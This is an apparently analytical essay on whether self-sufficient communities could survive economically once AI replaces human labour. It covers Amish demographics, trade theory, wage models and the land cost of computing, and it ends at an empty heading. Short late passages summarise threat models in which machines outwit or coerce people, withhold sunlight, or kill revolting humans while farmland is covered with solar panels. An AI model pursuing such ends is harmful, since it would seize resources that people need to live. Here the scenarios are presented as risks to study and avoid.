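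Amish retention used to be lower. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied 3,768 adult children from the Geauga settlement in Ohio. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, against 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. Over part of the same period, a growing share of the settlement's men worked in factories and construction rather than on farms, so leaving became less common despite more daily contact with outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who knew the outside world better could judge it better, and that the growing difference between the two ways of life strengthened Amish identity. The pattern was different in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where an earlier study found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers.

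Stricter groups seem to keep more of their children. Fewer than 6% leave the most traditional Amish groups, compared with about half in the most progressive, according to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explains there that progressive families already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so leaving changes less for their children. A community that relaxed its rules to make life more comfortable might therefore lose more of its young people.

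Departures also cluster within families. In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60% of families whose first child had left, compared with 15% of families whose first child stayed Amish. Younger siblings may be following the first child's example, or they may all be reacting to the same upbringing. A church of 400,000 can absorb the loss of a few large families, but a commune of 100, with perhaps 15 or 20 households, might not.

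The Amish have kept their children in their communities while selling furniture, milk and labour to the outside economy. Staying has therefore meant giving up much less than it would for people who had to live entirely from their own land.

### Doubling on fixed land

High retention creates a different problem, because a growing community eventually fills its land. Suppose 100 people who farm with horses and heat with wood need 55 hectares, and they start with 220 hectares. If their population doubles every 20 years, as the Amish population does, the land they need grows as follows.

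| Year | People | Hectares needed | Hectares short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| 40 | 400 | 220 | 0 |
| 60 | 800 | 440 | 220 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 880 | 660 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 1,760 | 1,540 |

The land is full after 40 years. Starting with twice as much land would give the community only another 20 years. From year 40, the community must do at least one of three things.

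The community can buy land if it has something to pay with and neighbours willing to sell. At first it would need about eight more hectares a year, and this amount would double every 20 years.

The community can hold its population at 400 by sending out about 14 people each year. If they start a new settlement, they need land for it, so the community's growth still requires more land. If they join the surrounding economy, they need someone there to employ or support them.

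The community can instead limit births, but it would have to start long before the land is full. About half of the Amish are under 20, the demographer Cory Anderson said in an interview published by Penn State. A population this young keeps growing for decades after couples start having only about two children each, because so many people have yet to become parents, and would nearly double by a standard demographic formula. To stop at about 400 people, the community would have to limit births from around year 20, when half its land was still spare and the reason for the limit was hard to see.

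The Amish mostly avoid this choice by buying farms elsewhere and by working for wages. Greksa and Korbin estimate that an Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage worker needs only two to four acres to graze the family's horses. Between 1973 and 1993 the number of farmers in Geauga hardly changed, from 260 to 269, but their share of the men fell from 31% to 17%. The settlement grew by adding people who bought their food with wages. If a machine-dominated economy had no use for those workers, the same families would need at least ten times as much land, or some other income.

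### Limits on having children

Population growth poses the same problem for a government that supports its citizens directly, except that the government runs out of money or goodwill instead of land. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin imagines a basic income generous enough for everyone to live well. Some people would want very large families, and other taxpayers would have to support children who would never produce anything. He concludes that such a guarantee would probably need restrictions on reproduction, or on which new beings qualify. Duvenaud agrees that unlimited reproduction would be "unstable in the long run".

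Duvenaud also worries that natural selection will favour whatever the government pays for. If each child brings a family another payment, the families with the most children will make up a growing share of the population, and others may have to copy them to keep their share of wealth or votes. He thinks the best available outcome is a carefully designed system of this kind, but he fears that people will settle on a bad one and be unable to change it.

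The danger is real but slow. At the present rate, the Amish would double ten times in 200 years, growing from 421,200 people to about 430 million, more than the current population of the United States. Their families have stayed large even where farmland has become scarce, so a government could not assume that growth would slow on its own. But few groups grow this fast, and a rich economy could support the extra people for several generations. A payment per household, or a fixed sum that parents divide among their children, would weaken the incentive to have more children without forbidding anyone to have a child, although children in large families would be poorer.

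A fully self-sufficient community takes no basic income, so the financial argument would not apply to it, but the argument about land would. A government that reserved land for such communities would have to decide whether to enlarge the reserve as they grew. If it decided not to, each community would have to enforce a limit on its own population, and some members would leave rather than accept it.

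### Children who did not choose to withdraw

Children born into a community that has opted out did not make that choice themselves. The Amish partly answer this objection by baptising only adults. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* describes a period of greater freedom, often called Rumspringa, which starts at about the age of 16, before young people decide whether to join the church. Those who refuse baptism keep much more contact with their families than those who join and later leave, whom the church excommunicates and shuns.

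Whether staying is a free choice depends on what else a young person could do. Amish schooling ends after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court has allowed. This leaves young people with fewer ways to earn a living outside the community, and almost all their friends and relatives are inside it. An 85% retention rate could therefore mean either that most of them like Amish life or that leaving is too hard. Departures at Geauga fell as young people increasingly worked alongside outsiders, which somewhat favours the first explanation.

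In a machine-dominated economy, a short education would matter less for earning a living, because even graduates would struggle to find work, but a lack of capital would matter more. Parents who exchanged their shares for land may have given up the only outside income their children could have inherited. Someone who leaves at 18 would then depend entirely on public support, if there is any. Going without modern medicine is harder to defend, because adults can choose to live without vaccines or insulin, but a child may die for lack of them before being old enough to choose.

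Children outside these communities don't choose their circumstances either. A child whose family lives on a basic income inherits the family's dependence on the government, and may have less say over their own life than a farmer's child has. But that child could probably still join a farming community later, whereas the farmer's child may have no way into the outside economy.

A community could reduce this difference by buying medical care for its children, teaching them about life outside and keeping an investment fund that pays each of them a sum at 18, whether they stay or go. These measures would make the children's consent more convincing, but they would require outside income. They would also make it easier to leave, which joint property had made harder for kibbutz members, so a community that treated its children more fairly might lose more of them.

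## Whether the option to withdraw guarantees a minimum living standard

People whom the outside economy no longer pays might still have withdrawal as a fallback. If farmers could feed themselves before the machines came, it seems they could do so afterwards, whatever happened to wages. They would trade with the machine economy only when trade gave them more than their own farms did, so trade could not leave them worse off. The argument has five premises:

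1. The group can live from its own land, tools and labour today.
2. It still owns the land and tools after the machines arrive.
3. The land still yields as much as before.
4. Members still know how to work it.
5. Outsiders neither take the group's property nor force it to trade.

If all five hold, the group's income can't fall below its autarky living standard, however productive the machines become.

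### The gains from trade

The argument has a respectable basis in economic theory. Samuelson argued in *The Gains from International Trade* (1939) that economists can prove some trade is better for a country than none, though they can't prove free trade is better than every other kind of trade.

The proof is short for a group too small to affect outside prices. Let a be the goods the group makes and consumes in autarky, and let p be the outside prices. Of everything the group could produce, let y be the combination worth most at those prices. The group could still produce a, so y must be worth at least as much:

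p·y ≥ p·a

The group can therefore sell y and buy back everything it used to have, often with something left over. Suppose a village grows 200 tonnes of grain and makes 100 coats a year, and outsiders start selling coats for a tenth of a tonne of grain each. If the village's tailors could grow another 60 tonnes by farming instead, the village would harvest 260 tonnes and trade 10 of them for 100 coats, leaving it with 50 more tonnes of grain than before. The proof does not depend on how good the outsiders are at making coats or growing grain.

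But the proof covers the village as a whole, so a tailor with no land to farm could lose most of their income while the farmers benefited from cheap coats. Later economists extended the result to countries large enough to affect world prices. They also showed that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though whether they would do so depends on politics.

The guaranteed minimum may also be far below what people have now. In a later article on globalisation, Samuelson showed that one kind of technical progress abroad can make a country poorer. An example from the economics site Mises Wire helps to explain how. An American worker can make 100 DVDs or 10 radios in a day, while a Somali worker can make 20 DVDs or 4 radios. Making one radio means giving up 10 DVDs for the American but only 5 for the Somali. If radios trade for 7 DVDs, the American can make DVDs all day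 and exchange them for about 14 radios.

Now suppose Somali workers learn to make 40 DVDs a day. They then give up 10 DVDs for each radio they make, as the American does, so neither side gains from trade and the American is back to 10 radios a day. Progress in Somalia can't leave the American with fewer than that, because the American can still make radios at home. An Amish settlement that lost its outside customers would likewise be poorer but still have its farms.

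### A hundred households

The option to withdraw protects whoever owns the land. Suppose 100 households live in a valley with 100 hectares of farmland. Each household can grow 3 tonnes of grain a year on one hectare and needs 1 tonne to live. A firm run by machines then offers to rent the land for 5 tonnes of grain per hectare each year.

If every household owns its hectare, each can farm it and get 3 tonnes, or rent it out and get 5. Either way, the household has enough to eat. If the firm later cuts its offer to half a tonne, the household can go back to farming once the lease ends, provided the soil is still good.

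Now suppose that ten households own ten hectares each and the other 90 are their tenants. A tenant who keeps 1 tonne to live on can pay at most 2 tonnes in rent. The owners can get 5 tonnes from the firm for the same land, so they have a strong reason to end the tenancies. The table assumes that each owner used to farm one hectare and charge tenants the full 2 tonnes for each of the other nine.

| Grain income per year | Before the firm's offer | After it |
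|---|---|---|
| Each of the 10 owners | 21 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Each of the 90 tenants, after rent | 1 tonne | 0 |
| All 100 households together | 300 tonnes | 500 tonnes |

The valley as a whole gains 200 tonnes, as the theory predicts. The owners could give every former tenant a tonne of grain and still have 41 tonnes each, nearly twice what they had before. If they don't, and no government makes them, the 90 households have nothing to eat and no land to withdraw to, even though they are as skilled and hard-working as they were the year before.

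A third of a hectare is enough to grow the 1 tonne a household needs. But if four children inherit a hectare in equal parts and start their own households, each household can grow only 0.75 tonnes. Land therefore protects people only as long as each new household has enough of it. Most people in rich countries own no farmland, so they are in the same position as the tenants.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

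The 90 households still own their labour, and comparative advantage should leave them some worthwhile trade with the machine economy. But the gain from trade is measured against what each side could produce alone, which for a household without land or tools is almost nothing. A wage of 0.2 tonnes a year would count as a gain for such a household, even though its members would starve.

The wage could easily be that low. Suppose people come closest to matching machines at mending fences, and a robot can do a person's yearly work for 0.2 tonnes' worth of grain. A firm would have no reason to pay a person more than that, and if dealing with a person cost it 0.25 tonnes a year, it would not hire one even for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an online essay, adds that people may use valuable inputs less efficiently than AI systems do and can adapt only so far.

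Some customers may prefer to hire a person. Each landowner in the valley could employ nine servants at 1 tonne each and still have 41 tonnes. This could save the 90 households, but the ten rich families might prefer robots.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. In his model, people and computers can both do each kind of work:

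X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the computing power used, and α is the computing power needed to match one worker. The total supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines need.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Food and energy production are probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

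This is compatible with comparative advantage, which does not require machines to specialise and leave some bottleneck work to people. As Restrepo points out, the classic theory of trade requires only one of two partners to specialise, and a very large partner may produce both goods. If machines made only bread and people made only wine, the supply of bread would grow forever while the supply of wine stood still, and at some point it would be worth having machines make wine too.

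Once machines can do a job, a person who does it frees computing power for something else. The worker's pay tends towards the value of that computing power:

wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If replacing a nurse would take computing power that costs $40,000 a year, the nurse earns about $40,000. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs.

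Wages therefore stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would add at most 10²⁸. Labour's share of income approaches zero even though wages do not.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. His proof has four steps:

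1. In a competitive market, firms already use workers and computers in the way that produces the most, so no rearrangement can raise total output.
2. Suppose a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moves to a zone without AGI and works as people did before. If output always rises in proportion to inputs, the group produces as much per person as the old economy did.
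3. The rest of the economy loses whatever these workers were adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their wages.
4. Since the move can't raise total output, their wages must have been at least as high as what they produce in the zone.

If workers produced $60,000 each before AGI and earned only $50,000 afterwards, moving them into Restrepo's zone, which amounts to a withdrawn community, would raise output by $10,000 per person. But the market was already producing as much as possible, so their average wage can't have fallen to $50,000. Nobody has to live in the zone, because the possibility of creating it is enough to keep the average wage up.

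### Where the proof stops working

The proof assumes that the zone takes nothing from the outside economy except its workers. In Restrepo's model, computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He accepts that the logic "breaks down" if the economy also depends on other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete for them.

Farmland is such a resource. Suppose ten of the valley's landless households get ten hectares as a zone without AGI. They grow 30 tonnes of grain on land for which the firm was paying 50 tonnes. Total output falls by at least 20 tonnes, even if the households were earning nothing before. The zone would therefore never arise in the market, and the proof no longer sets a lower limit on wages.

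Restrepo gives two answers. AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. The valley households' total income does rise, from 300 tonnes to 500, but his "we" covers both the ten families who then get 50 tonnes each and the 90 who get nothing.

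The proof is also weak for a small community because it assumes that 100 people can produce as much per person as an entire modern economy. A group that size can't run a hospital, a steelworks and a chip factory. A zone might need millions of inhabitants to match present wages. A commune can fall back only on what it makes from its own land and workshop, which is far less than the average wage in Restrepo's model.

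Some workers can also earn very little even when the average wage is high. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to replace each of nine workers and $1 million to replace the tenth. Their average wage is $109,000, but nine of them earn only $10,000. These nine could not simply set up their own zone, because Restrepo's argument applies only to a group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce. If the tenth worker was the only doctor, for example, the other nine would have no doctor.

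In *Discussion*, a comment for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy, as well as labour. His proof also compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. Today's economy is already partly automated, and they think it unclear whether workers would gain from full automation. They also worry that the owners of AI could become politically powerful enough to pay workers less than their work adds to output.

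### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett builds his argument on scarce resources in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay from a research institute that studies trends in AI. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

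wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

AGI can do any job a person can, so Barnett counts it as labour. Suppose that the exponents on labour, capital and land in the production function are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that AGI multiplies the labour supply by 100. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by only 37%, because each worker has as much capital as before and only land per worker has fallen. A 58% improvement in technology would then return wages to their original level.

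The result therefore depends on which of these grows fastest. Barnett thinks that in the short run AGI could push wages down by spreading faster than railways and factories did, but that faster innovation could also keep them up for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the fixed supply of land and energy should pull wages down.

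Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI needs energy and hardware but not food, so it could keep working at wages on which people would starve.

Barnett's formula also has a striking consequence for people who want to withdraw but own no land. If we divide the wage by the rent for one hectare, technology and capital both drop out, leaving

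hectares a worker can rent = (a/c) × W/L

If AGI multiplies labour by 100, a year's pay rents only a hundredth as much land. A worker who could once have rented ten hectares could then rent only 0.1 hectares, less than the 0.14 hectares needed for one person's vegetarian diet. This happens even if better technology lets the same wage buy more clothes, furniture and entertainment than ever. Landless people could therefore lose the option of withdrawing while seeming to get richer.

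Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that "economic models suggest" the same odds. But the odds are Barnett's own judgement, which allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. He didn't calculate them from his model, which has no dates in it.

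He also distinguishes wages from welfare, since people might live comfortably on investments, government support or charity. He is broadly optimistic that they will, but he doesn't rule out their losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

### Objections to Barnett

Some critics object that AI is a tool, so it should count as capital. In Barnett's formula more capital raises wages, as it generally did during the industrial era. But a power loom needed someone to run it, and Barnett is describing machines that don't. If people and machines can each produce everything on their own, output might simply be the sum of what each produces:

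Y = AK + BL

Adding machines to this economy leaves the wage at B. The objection therefore shows that AGI need not lower wages, but it depends on a model without land.

A more persuasive objection is that AI won't replace everyone at once. Doctors, for example, have licences that protect them, patients who want to talk to a person, and work in which mistakes are dangerous. People might also respond by working shorter hours or retiring earlier. Cost can delay automation too. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are good reasons to doubt that wages will collapse within 20 years, but much weaker reasons to doubt a collapse within the next century, because none of these protections is guaranteed to last that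 long.

Critics also find it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the physical limits of technology, since it would be so rich that a tiny fraction of its output could feed everyone. But the valley as a whole also becomes richer after the firm arrives, and 90 households get none of the gain. Barnett and these critics agree that people will probably live on something other than wages. People would then need to own property or rely on someone's generosity, and the critics largely assume that they will have one or the other.

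### When workers can't afford tools

Wages could collapse even if land were plentiful, because people also need tools. Suppose a person with a tractor can grow 100 tonnes of potatoes a year, while an AI system with the same tractor can grow 150. Competition between AI systems pushes the tractor's rent towards 150 tonnes. The person can't pay that and has to dig by hand, which might yield 2 tonnes. Building more tractors doesn't help if each new one also earns more with an AI driver.

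A simple model illustrates how far wages could fall. Suppose machines can work alone or with people, and that half the output of joint work goes to the machines' owners and half to the workers. Investors move machines to whichever use pays more. Each time machines become twice as productive on their own, the wage halves, because people are left with fewer machines to work with. The wage falls even though doubling every input would double output, as in Restrepo's model. His proof fails here too, because people in a zone without AGI would need tools that earn more elsewhere.

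Owning the tractor solves the problem, because its owner can rent it out for 150 tonnes or drive it and grow 100, and is better off either way than someone with a spade. But farming with a spade still requires land, and someone without any might not earn even the 2 tonnes.

### The premises that matter most

The debate about wages matters little to a household with its own land, tools and skills, which can still grow its 3 tonnes whether Restrepo or Barnett is right. The failure of one of the other premises would threaten the household much more.

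*Ownership* matters most, because people who never had land have no fallback. Owners can also give up their land voluntarily. Suppose a household trades its hectare for shares that pay 6 tonnes of grain a year. It is better off every year until the company fails, and then it has neither income nor land. Trade theory implies that a deal can leave both sides better off given what they have at the time, but not that a household will be safe after selling its means of survival. Renting the land out is safer than selling it, provided the tenant keeps it farmable. Some owners may also lose their land involuntarily, for example because they can't pay a tax on it.

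*Unchanged land* is a separate condition, because outsiders can damage a farm without ever trading with its owner. If a data centre upstream takes most of the river and the harvest falls from 3 tonnes to 0.8, the household can no longer live on its hectare. Gains from trade do not protect the household here, because it never agreed to give up the water. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on when markets remain efficient after AGI, requires every right that affects people's welfare to have a price, a clear owner or the protection of an institution. By that standard, the household would need an enforceable claim to the river water as well as a title to its field.

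*Preserved skills* are easier to secure, but maintaining them reduces income. A household that rents out its whole hectare for 30 years may have nobody left who knows how to farm. It could instead farm a third of the hectare, which would grow the 1 tonne it needs, and rent out the rest for 3.3 tonnes. Its income would be 4.3 tonnes a year instead of 5, but its children would learn to farm and part of the land would remain farmland.

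*Freedom from coercion* is the premise owners are least able to secure by themselves. The theory of trade compares trading with being left alone, but a much stronger neighbour can also take what it wants. In the valley, the firm pays 500 tonnes of grain a year in rent. If it could drive out all the owners at a one-off cost of 2,000 tonnes, the saved rent would cover that cost in four years, or in less than five months if the rent were 50 tonnes per hectare. Owners who can trade on better terms therefore depend more on a law or an army to protect them.

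## The opportunity cost of the community's land and energy

The sunlight that grows a community's wheat could also power computers, and a machine-dominated economy might pay far more for it than the wheat is worth. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) modelled what happens when people and machines compete for a resource in fixed supply.

### People and machines on the same land

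Korinek, an economist, describes people and machines in the same terms. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. Each population changes from one period to the next according to

L′ = G(x) × L

Here L is the labour the population supplies now, L′ is the labour it supplies next period, and x is what each member absorbs. G rises with x. The population grows when G(x) is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The subsistence level, s, is the value of x at which G(x) equals 1. For a machine, s is what it must absorb to keep running and be replaced.

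The two populations share everything the economy produces. In Korinek's simplest case, which has a single good, output is

Y = Tᵃ × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

T is the resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and a is the share of output that goes to its owners. A is productivity, and the subscripts stand for humans and machines. A machine can fully replace a person in this economy, but neither can replace land, so each additional worker of either kind adds less output than the one before.

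Machines can make room for more people if a machine adds more to output than it absorbs. Once people have filled the land, this requires that

(1 − a) × Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

Otherwise each machine uses up output that could have fed somebody.

Suppose there are 100 hectares of land, and landowners receive half of all output. A person and a machine are equally productive, but a person needs 1 tonne of grain a year, while a machine needs the equivalent of a quarter of a tonne. The condition becomes 2 > 1, so machines help. The table shows the populations at which growth stops, depending on who receives the land rent.

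| Who receives the land rent | People | Machines | Yearly wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before there are machines | 100 | 0 | 0.5 tonnes |
| People | 133 | 267 | 0.25 tonnes |
| People and machines, half each | 93 | 872 | 0.16 tonnes |
| Machines | 0 | 1,600 | 0.125 tonnes |

Even before the machines arrive, the wage is not enough to live on, so people depend on the rent. If people receive all the rent, the machines earn only their upkeep, and more people can live on the land than before. Korinek says this could be described as either people owning the machines or the machines being free but having no money. If the machines receive all the rent, people die out and the economy continues without them. Korinek rejects the common belief that an economy needs human customers.

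He then lets machines become more and more productive. He concludes that human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people go on receiving all the rent.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that people need. This would be true if, for example, machines were short only of rare metals and people only of farmland.
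- Machines need something that only human labour can help produce. A withdrawn community sells no labour, so it could not rely on this.

The one-good example is less bleak than this conclusion, because people die out only if they lose their land. Suppose machines become ten times as productive while their needs stay the same, and people keep their half of the rent. The wage falls from 0.16 tonnes to less than 0.02, but the rent rises so much that the land supports 765 people instead of 93.

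In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) considers how that could happen. Within the market, machines might start with some property and accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient. Patience alone could be enough. If people sold 1% of their remaining land each year to pay for other things, they would have 37% left after a century and 5% after three. Outside the market, machines might outwit people or use force. Korinek lists a "human reservation" as one policy, which would give people restricted property rights. A rule against selling the land would be one such restriction.

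The weakest part of the model is its treatment of human births. Korinek assumes that a population grows whenever its members have more than they need, but birth rates have fallen in nearly every country that has become rich. People who received all the rent would probably stay few and become wealthy instead of multiplying until they were back at subsistence. The model is therefore too pessimistic about landowners, but lower birth rates don't help people who can't afford food.

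### Which resource becomes scarce

Whether a farming community has anything that machines need depends on what runs short. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, separate things an economy can make more of, such as robots, power plants and computer chips, from things it can't, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Once machines can do all work, output in their model is

Y = A(K + L)ᵇM¹⁻ᵇ

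K is capital, L is labour and M is the resource in fixed supply. The owners of M receive the fraction 1 − b of all output, which Korinek and Suh set at 10% in a simulation. At that share, if output on a piece of land rose from $1 million to $100 million a year, its owners' income would rise from $100,000 to $10 million without any effort on their part.

Growth eventually stalls in this model because more and more capital has to share the same fixed resource, M. This also limits wages, which could otherwise rise forever if enough tasks remained too complex to automate. With a fixed resource, automation eventually outpaces investment however many such tasks remain, and in the simulation wages peak after about ten years.

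The 10% share is an assumption, and it would be higher if the resource were harder for machines to do without. Korinek and Suh also think it is hard to predict which resource will matter most. They expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short run, but the economy can build more of both. Rare earth minerals might matter for longer, and in the very long run the limit might be matter or energy itself. A wheat field with no ore under it would be worth little more than it is today if minerals were the limit, but outsiders would want it if the limit were sunlight.

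An economy can grow enormously without making farmland scarce, as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before it began. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. The new wealth came largely from factories, which took up little farmland, and Britain could import grain.

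### What one acre could run

Duvenaud's claim that a commune's acre could support millions of digital minds can be checked against present-day equipment. In *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) measured how much electricity large American solar plants produce per acre. They outlined the panels of 736 plants on satellite images and compared each area with the plant's recorded output. Their sample included 92% of the large plants that opened between 2007 and 2019.

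In 2019, the typical solar plant with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours per acre, an average of 51 kilowatts. Plants whose panels turn to follow the sun averaged 45 kilowatts per acre, because their rows need more space between them. These figures exclude unusable ground around the panels, but newer panels are more efficient. An acre can therefore supply about 50 kilowatts, given batteries for the night.

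That would run about 20 of the newest AI chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of its Rubin processors, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. Each can perform up to 17.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, so 20 could perform up to 350 quadrillion.

The number of minds this amounts to depends on how much computation a mind needs, which nobody knows. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as counting what the brain's cells do and scaling up from computer models of the visual system. He considers estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that there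 is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The table shows how far the acre's capacity is from a million minds under each estimate.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds on one acre | Improvement needed for a million | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 35,000 | 29 times | 10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 350 | 2,900 times | 24 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.5 | 290,000 times | 37 |
| 10²¹ | 0.00035 | 2.9 billion times | 65 |

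On the middle estimate, Duvenaud's acre could support about 350 digital minds in place of a commune of 100 people, far short of millions. The last column uses the trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If that trend continued, the acre could run a million minds after about 24 years, but chips may hit practical limits well before then.

Duvenaud's figure would require minds 400 times as energy-efficient as a human brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the acre's 50 kilowatts could power 2,500 brains, while a million minds would have only 0.05 watts each. This may be physically possible. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at that minimum, 50 kilowatts would let a million minds, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, erase roughly 17,000 bits per operation. But no one knows how to build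 a computer that efficient.

Several other things could change the result:

- *Precision.* If minds need 16-bit numbers, the same chips can run less than a quarter as many. At the highest speed NVIDIA advertises, which uses 4-bit numbers, they can run nearly three times as many. Real programs rarely reach either maximum.
- *Memory.* Carlsmith warns that memory is often the real bottleneck. He mentions a brain simulation in which the strengths of the connections alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Twenty Rubin chips hold under 6 terabytes of fast memory. AI systems built in other ways may need much less, and copies of one mind could share most of what they store.
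- *Speed.* A million minds could run on the acre today if they ran slowly enough. On the middle estimate, each would take almost eight years to live through one day.
- *Software.* Carlsmith assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. He also estimates what it takes to perform tasks, which leaves open whether the result would have experiences.

One acre is also too little land to use in the comparison if the community feeds itself. A vegetarian community of 100 with electric machines needs about 40 acres, which could run 14,000 minds on the middle estimate, or 140 for each person. If Duvenaud's commune buys its food, it uses similar farmland somewhere else, and outsiders could include that land in the comparison too.

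### Whether the computers could go elsewhere

The community's opportunity cost is much lower than it appears from these numbers, as long as the equipment could go elsewhere. Suppose an acre of computers would earn $100,000 a year on the community's field, after paying for the panels and chips, and $98,000 on the nearest empty desert. The field is worth only $2,000 a year more to the computers' builders than land that nobody wants. If every site on Earth were full and the best alternative were orbit, where the computers would earn $40,000, the field would be worth $60,000 a year to the builders.

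Wiblin objects that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources of space, and it does receive only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Cheap access to the rest of that light would keep the value of any particular field low.

Expanding into space would only postpone the scarcity, though. An economy whose energy use grows with its output needs about 31 doublings to go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the Sun's entire output. That takes about 730 years at 3% annual growth, but only 31 years if output doubles every year. Growth that fast couldn't continue much beyond the solar system, because nothing can travel to new resources faster than light.

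Duvenaud replied that a neighbour who wants to expand gains from using the next plot, whatever is available further away. The neighbour's choice depends on how much cheaper it is to use the field than to expand into orbit, and the size of the Sun hardly affects that difference. Land on Earth may keep this advantage for a long time because it is close to factories and existing computers.

Wiblin also suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that powerful groups would want to divide up space by agreement to avoid wasting it by fighting. They might build an AI system that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce the deal. Such a deal could set the Earth aside for people. Duvenaud agreed that coordination should become easier, but he expects human influence to shrink at the same time. People would benefit only if they still had a say in the agreement.

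The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued in an essay that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would not spare the Earth even a little sunlight. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $45 out of a fortune of $100 billion, but the small size of the share is not in itself a reason to give it up. A stranger can't count on getting $45 from a billionaire. A superintelligence that cared only about producing more of something would have a use for the last bit of sunlight.

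But the same arithmetic also supports the opposite view, because a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could leave them the Earth with almost no effect on its other aims. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would care at all, and we can't work that out from the size of space.

### Farmland under solar panels

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone. One scenario involves no intention to kill, but neither concern nor law protects people. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than farming it. Food supplies shrink, and people have too little money or political power to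 stop the change. Machines kill some who revolt, and within a few years of the worldwide end of farming, most other people have starved or died from other effects of the machine economy. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can avoid.

Solar panels already bring in much more money per acre than corn does. An acre of corn that yields 180 bushels brings in $720 a year at $4 a bushel, while an acre of panels brings in about $18,000 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Panels have not displaced corn, because they are expensive to build, at about $350,000 an acre if they cost $1 per watt, and they need a grid connection and a buyer for the power. Most of these obstacles would disappear if robots made panels cheaply and machines would buy any amount of electricity.

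But as farms closed, food prices would rise, and some land would go back to crops as long as hungry people had money to spend. The scenario therefore depends on people being too poor to outbid machines for land or its products. It applies to people who buy their food, like the valley's 90 landless households. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why a family that owned its farm and ate what it grew would agree to cover the fields with panels.

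### What data-centre developers have offered

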